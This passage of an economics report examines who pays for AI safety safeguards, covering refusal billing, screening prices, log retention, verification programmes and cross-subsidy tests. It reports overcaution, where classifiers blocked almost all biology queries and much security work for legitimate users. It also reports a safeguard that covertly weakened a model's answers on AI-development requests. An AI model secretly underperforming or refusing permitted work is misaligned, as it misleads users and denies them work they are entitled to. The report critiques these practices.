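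The split changes over time. A provider that has already bought its chips will keep running them even if it earns less, so εs is low at first. If εs is 0.5, buyers bear a third of the cost. Over several years the provider can build more data centres or fewer, and if εs rises to 10, buyers bear 91%.

Buyers' share of the cost also depends on whether rivals have the same cost. The example assumes that every provider runs the safeguard. If only one does, its customers can switch to a rival, and the elasticity of demand for its service might be 30 instead of 1. Buyers would then bear about 9% of the cost.

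The formula covers only costs that grow with use. Four safety engineers cost the same whether traffic rises or falls, so their salaries affect prices only indirectly, by influencing which companies stay in the market.

Market power complicates the rule further. Suppose a single company sells a model and its cost per request is constant. If demand falls along a straight line as the price rises, the most profitable response to a safeguard that costs 0.05 cents per request is to raise the price by half that amount, 0.025 cents. But if demand has a constant elasticity of 2, the most profitable price is always twice the cost per request, so the same safeguard raises the price by 0.1 cents. An outsider can't tell which case is closer to the truth without the company's sales data.

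Under a flat subscription, a user who sends 2,000 messages a month pays the same fee as one who sends 20, even though light screening costs the provider $1 for the first and one cent for the second. The provider can recover this cost without raising the fee, either by tightening usage limits or by making a cheaper model the default.

Some companies also sell below cost to win customers. Their investors cover the loss, including the cost of any added safeguard, until prices rise. Low prices alone don't prove this is happening. OpenAI lists the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-priced model, as promotional until at least 21 November 2026. The model could still be profitable at that price, but a promotional price is a poor guide to what the service costs to run.

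### Overhead inside the token price

Most safety overhead has no separate price. OpenAI lists $10 per 1,000 web searches, a fee for running code and a 10% surcharge for processing data in a chosen region, but no charge for the classifiers that screen ordinary requests. Anthropic doesn't list a charge for them either.

Screening also costs too little to detect in price changes. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Its predecessor cost $0.20 and $1.20. If safeguards made up 1% of the new input price, that would be a tenth of a cent per million tokens, compared with a price cut of ten cents. OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient computing and caching.

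Security specialists do see a separate price. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI lists as a cybersecurity model, costs $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The site owner's request, with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, would cost 6.25 cents on Cyber and 1.8 cents on Sol.

OpenAI does not explain the difference. It might cover vetting customers, extra training or the expense of running a model with few users, or OpenAI may charge what security firms will pay. The previous cyber model had the same price as the current one, when the general model cost $5 and $30. The gap has grown because the general model became cheaper, which suggests that OpenAI does not set the cyber price as a fixed markup.

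### When a refusal costs money

If a classifier stops a request before the model writes anything, Anthropic charges for the refusal in some categories and not in others.

| Category | What the classifier looks for | Does Anthropic bill the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Help with biological harm | Yes |
| Competing models | Help with developing rival AI models | Yes |
| Reasoning extraction | Attempts to make the model reproduce its private reasoning | Yes |
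| Cyber | Help with malware or attacks | No |
| General harms | Other breaches of the usage policy | No |

These are the rules as of September 2026, and Anthropic says the billed categories may change as it measures its classifiers' mistakes. It says it bills for the current three to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and because it finds few false positives in them.

Charging for refusals mainly deters automated attacks. If refusals were free, an attacker could test millions of rewordings, limited only by the cap on requests. At Fable 5.2's price, a refused request of 2,000 tokens costs 1.6 cents, so ten million attempts would cost $160,000. The charge deters human attackers much less. Anthropic's red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the probe-led cascade in about 1,736 hours. If each attempt had been billed as a 2,000-token refusal, the total would have been about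 $3,200, or 3% of the value of their time at $60 an hour.

A harmless user in a billed category pays for an empty response. Suppose a virologist asks a question as long as the site owner's. She pays 1.6 cents for the refusal and 2.25 cents for an answer from Opus 5. The total of 3.85 cents is 7% more than an answer from Fable, the stronger model, would have cost. The site owner, whose question falls under cyber, pays nothing for the refusal and 2.25 cents for the answer. Fallback credit doesn't remove this difference, because it covers only the cost of rebuilding the cache.

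The charge for a refusal grows with the length of the prompt. A refusal on an uncached document of 100,000 tokens costs 80 cents. Developers can also incur charges by accident. A prompt that asks the model to fill in a field called "reasoning" may trigger the reasoning-extraction classifier, and Anthropic recommends no fallback model for that category, so the developer has to change the prompt. If an overnight job sent 10,000 such requests of 2,000 tokens each and the classifier refused them all, the developer would owe $160.

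"Few false positives" is also weak reassurance. Anthropic is referring to their volume, which can be low even when most refusals are mistakes, as in the earlier example of light screening. The count also depends on how a mistake is defined. A refusal may be correct under a deliberately broad biology policy and still block a legitimate scientist.

For most users, the charge for a refused request is minor compared with losing the answer. If the hypothetical service billed all 500,000 of its wrongful refusals at 1.6 cents each, users would pay $8,000 a year, while losing the answers would cost them $1 million at $2 each. The charge is harder to defend when the refused request involves work on competing models, because Anthropic's commercial terms restrict that work and the classifier protects the company's business as well as the public.

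When Anthropic does not bill for a refusal, it initially bears the cost of the screening but may recover it through the general token price. If it does, ordinary customers help pay for mistakes in the cyber category, whereas the flagged customer pays for mistakes in biology.

### Screening sold as a separate product

Firms that build on a model often add their own screening, which can cost anywhere from nothing to several times as much as the model.

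OpenAI's API customers can use its moderation model for free, and this use doesn't count towards their monthly limits (OpenAI, *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?*).

OpenAI also sells a general tool that can do the same kind of job using a firm's own rules. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a version of GPT-6 Luna for questions with a limited set of answers, such as how to classify a message. *OpenAI 宣布全面开放决策 API* (杨, 2026), a report from the Chinese news site DoNews, lists the price as $0.10 per million input tokens, or $0.01 per million if they are cached, with no charge for output. One request can contain up to 400 questions, so a firm could check a message against a long list of rules while paying to process the message only once.

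Amazon charges for filters by the length of the text they check. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists $0.15 per 1,000 text units, of up to 1,000 characters each, for content filters, and the same for filters that block topics the customer has chosen. Amazon also hosts gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of OpenAI models for checking text, at ordinary token prices.

Microsoft uses the same measure but calls it a text record. It offers 5,000 records a month free. Beyond that, it charges $0.38 per 1,000 records, according to Turbo360, which sells software for managing cloud costs. Google Cloud prices a similar product, Model Armor, by the token.

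The table applies these prices to the site owner's exchange. At 3.5 characters per token, the question has about 7,000 characters and the answer 1,750, which makes nine text units. For the two classifiers priced by token, the calculation adds 500 tokens of rules and an assumed 200 tokens of output from gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Screening service | Cost of checking the exchange | Compared with Fable 5.2's 3.6 cents | Compared with GPT-6 Luna's 0.045 cents |
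|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation model | Free | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B on Amazon | 0.025 cents | 0.7% | 56% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 0.03 cents | 0.8% | 67% |
| Amazon content filters | 0.135 cents | 3.8% | 300% |
| Amazon content filters and blocked topics | 0.27 cents | 7.5% | 600% |
| Microsoft, one text feature | 0.34 cents | 9.5% | 760% |

These services detect different things, so a lower price doesn't make one a better buy. But a firm that uses a very cheap model could spend three times as much on Amazon's content filters as on the model. The firm pays the whole fee, while much of the benefit may go to people outside it, so it has a strong reason not to buy the filters. Free moderation removes that reason, but OpenAI has to recover the cost elsewhere, possibly from API customers who never use the moderation model.

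Pricing by text unit makes short messages expensive for their length, since a message of 60 characters costs as much to check as one of 1,000. In Amazon's example, a support chatbot handles 1,000 queries an hour, each with a 200-character question and a 1,500-character answer. Each exchange counts as three units, and the two filters together cost $0.90 an hour. Screening the chatbot's messages all year would cost about $7,900.

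Screening prices have fallen, though less steadily than model prices. *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) gave Microsoft's launch price as $0.75 per 1,000 records, about twice today's rate. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (AWS, 2024) announced an 80% cut in the price of content filters, to $0.15, which Amazon still listed in August 2026. The next month, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-6 Luna, and the model's price for the site owner's exchange fell from 0.1 cents to 0.045. Amazon's filter price stayed the same, so it went from 1.35 times the model's price to three times.

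Resellers can also charge for a safeguard that the developer provides for free. On 7 August 2026, LLM Gateway, which resells access to many models, began charging a flat fee for every moderation request, including requests to OpenAI's free moderation model. Accounts without credit lost access to moderation until they topped up. Customers who connected their own OpenAI account to the gateway avoided the fee. The fee is the same for one message as for a batch of fifty, so a chat service that has to check each message as it arrives can pay fifty times as much per message as a firm that screens old posts in batches of that size.

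### Storage and review moved to the customer

Customers bear some of the overhead by doing extra work. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for the Fable models lets its monitors find misuse spread over several conversations or accounts. One concern was stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that someone using a stolen key can send requests that look ordinary individually.

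Because the rule lets a new supplier hold a bank's data, the bank may have to notify its clients, rewrite contracts and audit the supplier's storage. Anthropic expected to lose business over this. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic called the policy a real risk to its success, "especially if competitors do not follow". Anthropic itself would bear the cost of any sales lost to the safeguard.

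Its answer was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets the customer keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated monitors analyse a moving window of recent traffic and send any alerts to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that Anthropic charges nothing for this and that token prices stay the same. The customer pays its cloud provider for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data.

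Staff time is likely to cost far more than storage. Suppose a bank sends ten million requests a month, each with 2,500 tokens. Thirty days of text takes up about 88 gigabytes, which costs about $2 a month to store at an assumed 2.3 cents per gigabyte. Moving all of it out of the cloud once, at an assumed nine cents per gigabyte, would add $8. If one request in 10,000 raises an alert and each alert takes five minutes to review, the reviews take 83 hours a month and cost $5,000 at $60 an hour. Agents that send much longer prompts would need more storage, but storing and moving even 40 times as much text would cost only about $400 a month.

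Help Net Security sums up the change for a security manager as "the alert queue is now yours to staff". Many customers wanted to review alerts themselves, because rules on legal or medical confidentiality can limit who may read their data and their own reviewers already have clearance. The transfer of work is therefore partly a benefit to customers as well as a saving for Anthropic.

The system suits large companies best. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the 100 largest American companies, and Help Net Security points out that these were large buyers who chose to take part. If setting up the storage, keys and procedures takes 80 hours, the work costs $4,800. Spread over the first year's requests, that is 0.004 cents each for the bank, which sends 120 million, and four cents each for a clinic that sends 120,000.

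OpenAI's counterpart is Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced it as a preview in August, before Anthropic announced its own system. Customers can store their content themselves, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The announcement gives no price. Under OpenAI's current guide, customers who want OpenAI to retain nothing must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements, so they also pay for the setup.

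The two systems differ in what happens after an alert. Anthropic sends it to the customer to handle. With Private Safety Processing, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can check its own records and appeal. If the only proof of its innocence is in those records, it may have to show OpenAI the confidential material that the system was supposed to protect. A false alarm could then reduce the customer's privacy as well as take up staff time.

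OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw these privacy arrangements for particular models and customers. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it, after notifying the customer in writing.

### Working out the final bill

Providers rarely publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders have to infer who ultimately bears the cost. The few published figures, such as Anthropic's 1% for its classifiers and OpenAI's 20% for monitoring its own models, are shares of computing and leave out staff. They also don't measure how much of the cost a company passed on.

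An outsider could learn more by comparing prices when a safeguard changes on one model but not on similar ones. If the models' prices had moved together before the change and diverged after it, the gap would roughly measure how much of the cost the provider passed on to customers. The change in cost would have to be large, because a 1% overhead would be hard to distinguish from ordinary price cuts. Safeguards sold for a separate fee offer a better chance of measuring this. Researchers could check whether firms that bought Amazon's filters lowered their own prices after Amazon cut the filters' price by 80% in 2024.

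An upper limit on what ordinary customers pay is easier to estimate for light safeguards. If screening adds 1% to computing costs and competition forces providers to pass on the full increase, a business that spends $10,000 a year on tokens pays at most about $100 of that for screening. Market power could raise that figure, and a safeguard that needs 20% more computing would raise it much further.

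The last column of the table gives the most likely next step for each cost, based on the incidence rule and not on measurements.

| Who pays first | Form of payment | Example | Where the cost may go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Computing that it does not bill | Cyber refusals, OpenAI's free moderation model | Token buyers or investors |
| Token buyers | Part of the general price | Classifiers on Fable 5.2 | Their own customers |
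| Security specialists | A more expensive model | GPT-5.6 Cyber | Their clients |
| Wrongly flagged API customers | Tokens for an empty response | Biology refusals on Fable | Mostly stays with them |
| Firms that add screening | A fee per text unit, token or request | Amazon's content filters | Their users, or third parties if the firm skips the check |
| Businesses that keep their own records | Cloud bills, setup and staff time | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Private Safety Processing | Their clients |

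## Counting what legitimate users lose when they are wrongly flagged

Users who are wrongly flagged can lose hours of work, but providers tend to report false positives as a single average rate, which gives little information about which users lose that time.

### How an average hides the burden

Suppose 1% of a service's users work in a field that its safeguards cover, and the service diverts half of their requests to a weaker model. If everyone sends the same number of requests and nobody else has any diverted, the overall rate is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. Diverting one request in 200 at random would produce the same rate. If each user sends 1,000 requests a year, random diversion would give everyone about five weaker answers, while the safeguards give 500 to each user in the covered field and none to anyone else.

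Wrongly flagging 500 of a specialist's questions probably does more than 100 times the damage of wrongly flagging five. A user can reword five questions, but a specialist can't plan a project around a tool that fails half the time, and so also loses much of the value of the answers it does give.

Much lower averages can hide the same problem. The light screening on the invented service refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. If specialists sent 1% of the traffic and received all of those refusals, 5% of their requests would be refused. If refusals were independent, a 20-request task would then have about a 64% chance of at least one refusal.

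The overall rate can also improve because people give up and leave. If half the specialists in the first example left, the rate would fall from 0.5% to about 0.25% with no change to the safeguard.

### What to measure

A provider could publish the following figures without revealing how its classifiers work.

| Measure | What it would reveal | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate by field | Whether a few professions bear most of the burden | Sample each field separately |
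| Flag rate by language | Whether the same question is riskier to ask in Swahili than in English | Translate a fixed set of harmless questions |
| Flag rate by customer type | Differences between students, companies, hospitals and security teams | Use account records |
| Share of users with more than a tenth of their requests flagged | How concentrated the flags are | Count flags per user |
| Value of the lost work | Which flags matter most | Survey flagged users and track abandoned tasks |
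| Departures after a flag | Losses that later flag rates miss | Compare with similar users who had no flag |

Sampling each field separately matters because specialists are rare. A random sample of 5,000 conversations would include only about 50 from a group that makes up 1% of traffic. If the safeguard flagged five of those 50, the group's true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. A sample of 1,000 conversations from that group would narrow the range to about 8–12%.

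A fair count should also include people whom a deliberately broad policy blocks, such as a vaccine researcher when the policy covers all virology.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic initially reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could mean that every user loses about one session in 20, or that about one user in 20 loses every session.

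Biologists were much closer to losing every session. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked".

Anthropic accepted this to release the model sooner, estimating that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. The argument is strong for the first few weeks after launch. Biologists would have gone without Fable during a delay too, and they could still use Opus, so the early launch helped other users without taking anything from biologists. The argument weakens with time because it justifies a broad block only while a narrower one is unavailable.

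At launch, Anthropic also reported that its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Outside biologists could use Opus instead, so the tenfold figure doesn't measure their loss, but it suggests that access to Mythos 5 was worth a lot.

### Hidden limits on AI development

Under another safeguard, Fable answered requests about building advanced AI models less effectively, at first without telling the user. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

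On the invented service, 0.03% would be 300,000 requests a year, and in each case a hidden safeguard could do more harm than an open refusal. A researcher who sees a refusal can try another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may conclude that the idea was bad and drop it. Users also can't report mistakes they can't see, so the provider loses one of its main ways of finding false positives.

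Criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access to tools for his research without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a research group, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere, so the technology would keep advancing but under the control of fewer people. Anthropic defended the limits as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms.

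The next day, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. It kept the safeguard in place and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. According to the change log of the revised system card, these safeguards no longer differ in nature from the model's others. The change addressed Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's about power, because an outside developer still gets a weaker model for this work.

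US export controls then took Fable off the market for a while, which had nothing to do with false positives.

### What the August update changed

Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in August by rewriting the classifier's list of forbidden and permitted content to describe harmless uses in detail, asking experts to comment on the changes, and retraining the classifier. People could then ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks.

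Professional biologists gained much less, because Anthropic still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Good and harmful work in these fields can involve the same steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

The reported 85% cut in biology fallbacks could have occurred without any improvement for professionals. Suppose patients and students had accounted for 85 of every 100 fallbacks and professionals for the other 15. An update that eliminated only the 85 affecting patients and students would achieve that cut. If a fallback costs a patient or student 50 cents and a professional $20, the total loss would fall by only 12%, from $342.50 to $300.

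Anthropic's later wording suggests that the gains did go mainly to non-specialists. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version, describes the 85% as a reduction for harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. In late August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted one-year subscriptions, but biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to Opus models.

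### Later versions

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, had looser cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, rather than from better detection. Fable still couldn't write code to exploit them, carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks that check a system's defences), or search compiled programs for flaws.

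Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes these interventions as a major complaint among developers. Perla's business benefits when customers use several models, so his account is weak evidence of how many left.

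Anthropic kept the same basic arrangement for Fable 5.2, released in November. So five months after the launch, a professional biologist still needed Anthropic's approval to get what a programmer could get by subscribing.

### Trouble for independent evaluators

Independent testers and the buyers who rely on their results also lose out when a safeguard diverts the testers' questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes how several organisations handled Fable 5.

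An overall score, like an overall flag rate, can hide a large loss in one area. Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th.

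The gap between the two science scores means that, on about 38 of every 100 questions, Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly. A scientist with fallback turned on would have lost little on these questions, but a developer who had not set it up would have lost two-fifths of the correct answers. Scientists with fallback probably lose more in practice, because questions from real research may be harder for Opus.

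On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed itself and 17.6% on tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch to Opus may not account for the whole difference.

Artificial Analysis, another testing company, published blended scores in which Opus answered about 8% of the tasks. Buyers can reasonably use such a score to judge the service, but it is a poor measure of the model's ability. It can also go out of date when Anthropic adjusts a classifier, even if the model stays the same.

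The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, chose not to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret test questions for 30 days. The public lost an independent result because of a safeguard, even though no classifier had flagged anything.

Anthropic now publishes some comparisons that outsiders could not make. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. On a scientific version of the test, the gap between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 was 0.7 percentage points. These figures are averages over a particular mix of tasks, so they can hide larger losses on some of them.

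### The "safety penalty" for security teams

Security analysts often need to read malicious code or understand how an attack works, and a classifier can easily mistake this for planning an attack. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that analysts have to go back to doing the work by hand after every refusal, while attackers avoid the problem by choosing open-weight models with fewer restrictions. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have another model ready.

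The cost of such a refusal depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to do the work by hand. On an ordinary day, the refusal costs $30 of the analyst's time, at $60 an hour. During an attack that costs the business $10,000 an hour, the same half-hour delay costs about $5,000, as much as 2,500 refusals at the $2 average used for the invented service.

Bianco works for Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm. Cisco sells incident response services, so it gains if companies doubt that a general-purpose AI service can protect them. It was also better placed than most because it was among the launch partners that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April for defensive work (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

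Bianco's main example, the refusals that hindered investigators at Hugging Face, is second-hand, and a single case can't show how often such refusals happen. He was also writing a week before Fable 5.1 loosened its cybersecurity safeguards, although penetration testers would have noticed little difference.

### Verification schemes

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer vetted users looser safeguards. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work, while safeguards in other fields stay in place. Its Cyber Verification Program does the same for defensive security work and has had three levels of access since October.

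Verified customers don't pay more per token, since Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same prices as for Fable 5.2. The extra burden on them is the work of qualifying.

OpenAI's biology form shows how much work that can be. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an applicant must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organisation. The research has to fit the organisation's mission, and OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time. The form also asks the organisation to attest that it has:

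- policies on misconduct and channels for reporting it;
- controls against misuse by its own staff, such as regular reviews of who has access;
- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme.

The organisation must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. It also takes on part of the financial risk of misuse, because it must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties if someone uses the access in breach of the terms. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this indemnity are exempt. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund at its sole discretion.

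These conditions compensate for the looser safeguards on verified accounts, which an attacker could exploit by stealing credentials or working for the organisation that holds the account. But they favour institutions that already have lawyers and compliance staff. An independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them, and a three-person start-up may have nobody to monitor insiders. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is limited to selected institutions with service agreements, although OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers.

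Location can also rule people out. When Mythos 5.1 was released in September, it was available only to a set of US organisations, so a virologist in Nairobi could not have used it even with the right paperwork. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad.

Whether applying is worthwhile depends on the size of the team. Suppose each scientist in a laboratory has 500 requests diverted a year and loses $2 on each, for a yearly loss of $1,000. If the application takes 40 hours and the reviews and reporting take another 60 hours a year, the first year costs $6,000 at $60 an hour. A laboratory with 50 scientists would spend that to avoid losing $50,000, but one with three scientists would avoid losing only $3,000, so it is better off accepting the weaker answers.

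| Laboratory | Yearly loss without verification | First-year cost of verification | Cheaper choice | Cost per scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scientists | $50,000 | $6,000 | Apply | $120 |
| 3 scientists | $3,000 | $6,000 | Accept weaker answers | $1,000 |
| 1 independent scientist | $1,000 | Cannot qualify | None | $1,000 |

Verification therefore removes most of the loss for large laboratories in exchange for a smaller burden of paperwork, but small laboratories and independent scientists still lose as much as before. A provider could reduce the fixed burden of applying by accepting checks others have already made, such as a university's biosafety approval, or by letting one institution apply for several small ones.

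Verification suits people with a lasting need for access. The owner of the defaced website needs just one afternoon of help responding to an attack, and an application from her would not be approved in time. Only a more accurate classifier or a better fallback would reduce the loss for people like her.

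## Testing a set of charges for cross-subsidy

A laboratory that has gone through verification may wonder whether it is now paying its own share of the safety overhead or someone else's, and a novelist who never asks about viruses may wonder the same about the general token price. The economist Gerald Faulhaber made this question precise in *Cross-Subsidization: Pricing in Public Enterprises* (1975) for public and regulated enterprises that supply several services at a shared cost.

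### Two limits on what a group pays

The incremental cost of a group of customers is how much the provider's total cost rises when it serves that group as well as all the others. The group's stand-alone cost is what an efficient provider would spend to serve only that group. When total revenue equals total cost, charges are free of cross-subsidy if every group, and every combination of groups, pays at least its incremental cost and at most its stand-alone cost.

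If a group of customers pays less than its incremental cost, the other customers would be better off without it. A group that pays more than its stand-alone cost could get the same service for less from a supplier that served only that group. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, therefore describes the incremental test as a way to find who receives a cross-subsidy and the stand-alone test as a way to find who pays for it.

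In symbols, let c(S) be the cost of serving the groups in S, r(S) what those groups pay, and N all the groups together. The condition for every S is

c(N) − c(N without S) ≤ r(S) ≤ c(S)

If the provider exactly breaks even, total charges equal c(N). So if the groups in S pay more than c(S), the remaining groups pay less than their incremental cost, c(N) − c(S). The reverse also holds, so charges that breach one limit always breach the other.

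These tests show only whether some customers would do better without the others, not whether the charges are fair. Pittman (2010), in *Against the Stand-Alone-Cost Test in U.S. Freight Rail Regulation*, quotes Faulhaber's own warning that subsidy-free prices "do not necessarily promote the common weal or bring about social justice".

### An example with three groups

Suppose a provider spends $14 million a year on safeguards for three groups of customers: general chat (A), software security (B) and life sciences (C). All the figures are invented.

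| Safeguard | Groups that need it | Cost, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and a general classifier | A, B and C | 2 |
| Monitoring of general chat | A | 2 |
| Vetting of specialist customers | B and C | 1 |
| Cyber classifier and its reviewers | B | 4 |
| Biology classifier and its reviewers | C | 5 |

Serving A alone would cost 2 + 2 = 4. Serving B and C without A would cost 12, so A's incremental cost is 14 − 12 = 2. The next table gives both limits for every combination and compares them with two ways of charging. One splits the bill equally, and the other splits it in proportion to traffic, of which A has 90% and B and C have 5% each.

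| Groups | Incremental cost | Stand-alone cost | Equal split | By traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4.67 | 12.6 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 4.67 | 0.7 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 4.67 | 0.7 |
| A and B | 6 | 9 | 9.33 | 13.3 |
| A and C | 7 | 10 | 9.33 | 13.3 |
| B and C | 10 | 12 | 9.33 | 1.4 |

The equal split charges general users $0.67 million more than their stand-alone cost and life sciences $0.33 million less than its incremental cost. Software security passes when tested by itself, but software security and life sciences together pay $0.67 million less than the incremental cost of serving both, which is the amount that general users overpay.

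Charging by traffic is much further from passing the test. General users pay more than three times what their own safeguards would cost, while the specialists pay $1.4 million towards a service that adds $10 million to the total cost. A provider that recovers its safety costs through a uniform token price is charging roughly by traffic.

Part of the bill can still reasonably be split by traffic. If each group pays for the safeguards only it needs, and all three split the other $3 million by traffic, general users pay $4.7 million. That is still too much, because it includes 90% of the cost of a vetting team they don't need. If only the specialists pay for vetting, the general users' bill falls to $3.8 million and the charges pass every test.

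*Cost Allocations and Game Theory* (Berg, 1984) describes two other customary formulas, which divide shared costs in proportion to either revenue or the costs a firm can attribute directly to each service. The second formula gives charges of 2.55, 5.09 and 6.36 in the example, which also pass the test.

### Common errors in applying the tests

Faulhaber wrote *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* (2005) thirty years after his original article because people had often misunderstood and misapplied the tests.

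Testing each group but not combinations of groups can miss a cross-subsidy. Charges of 4 for A, 7 for B and 3 for C never exceed any single group's stand-alone cost, but A and B together pay 11 for safeguards that they could have for 9. With three groups, running both tests on each group would reveal the problem, because C pays less than its incremental cost of 5. With four or more, a pair can fail even when every single group passes both tests. Ten groups have 1,022 combinations to check, including the single groups.

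The stand-alone test can mislead when the provider earns economic profits, meaning profits above a normal return on capital. Suppose the three groups pay $5 million, $5.5 million and $6.5 million, a total of $17 million. General users pay more than their stand-alone cost, but every group and combination of groups covers its incremental cost, so the excess goes to the provider's owners and not to other customers. Faulhaber, in a passage that Pittman quotes, wrote that the stand-alone tests "are not helpful under conditions of positive economic profits". The incremental test is the one to use for such a provider.

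Sidak explains in *Maximizing the U.S. Postal Service's Profits from Competitive Products* that the reverse is true for a provider that makes a loss. If the groups pay $2 million, $4 million and $4 million, life sciences falls $1 million short of its incremental cost, but no group pays more than its stand-alone cost. Investors cover the gap, so no group subsidizes another. The charges correctly pass the stand-alone test, but passing doesn't mean that every group covers the cost it adds. An AI company that sells below cost to win customers could therefore be undercharging specialists without overcharging anyone.

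### Choosing one set of charges

The tests rule out charges that involve a cross-subsidy, but they rarely leave only one acceptable set. In the example, any charge to general users from $2 million to $4 million would pass. Some well-known pricing rules can produce charges outside the limits. *Approaches To Public Utility Pricing*, a chapter on Indian postal charges, notes this of Ramsey prices, which put higher mark-ups on buyers who respond less to price.

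The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives a single set of charges. It supposes that the groups join the service one at a time and that each pays whatever it adds to the cost when it arrives. Because early arrivals pay for shared safeguards that later ones get free, each group's charge is the average of what it would pay across every possible order.

| Order of joining | A pays | B pays | C pays |
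|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 2.67 | 5.17 | 6.17 |

Each average lies within that group's limits. The pairs also pass the test. A and B together pay 7.83, A and C pay 8.83, and B and C pay 11.33.

Sidak gives the shortcut of dividing each cost equally among the groups that need it. General users pay their own $2 million plus a third of the $2 million that everyone shares, for a total of $2.67 million. Life sciences pays its own $5 million, half of the vetting cost, and a third of the shared $2 million, for a total of $6.17 million.

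According to *Cost Allocation* (Young 1985), Shapley shares always pass the tests if the cost of adding a group never rises as the provider serves more of the others. Otherwise they can fail, as in an example Young based on cost figures for the dams of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public power and flood-control agency. Young supposed that the whole project had run over budget. Under the Shapley shares, navigation and power would then together pay $380.1 million, although a project for those two purposes alone would have cost $378.8 million.

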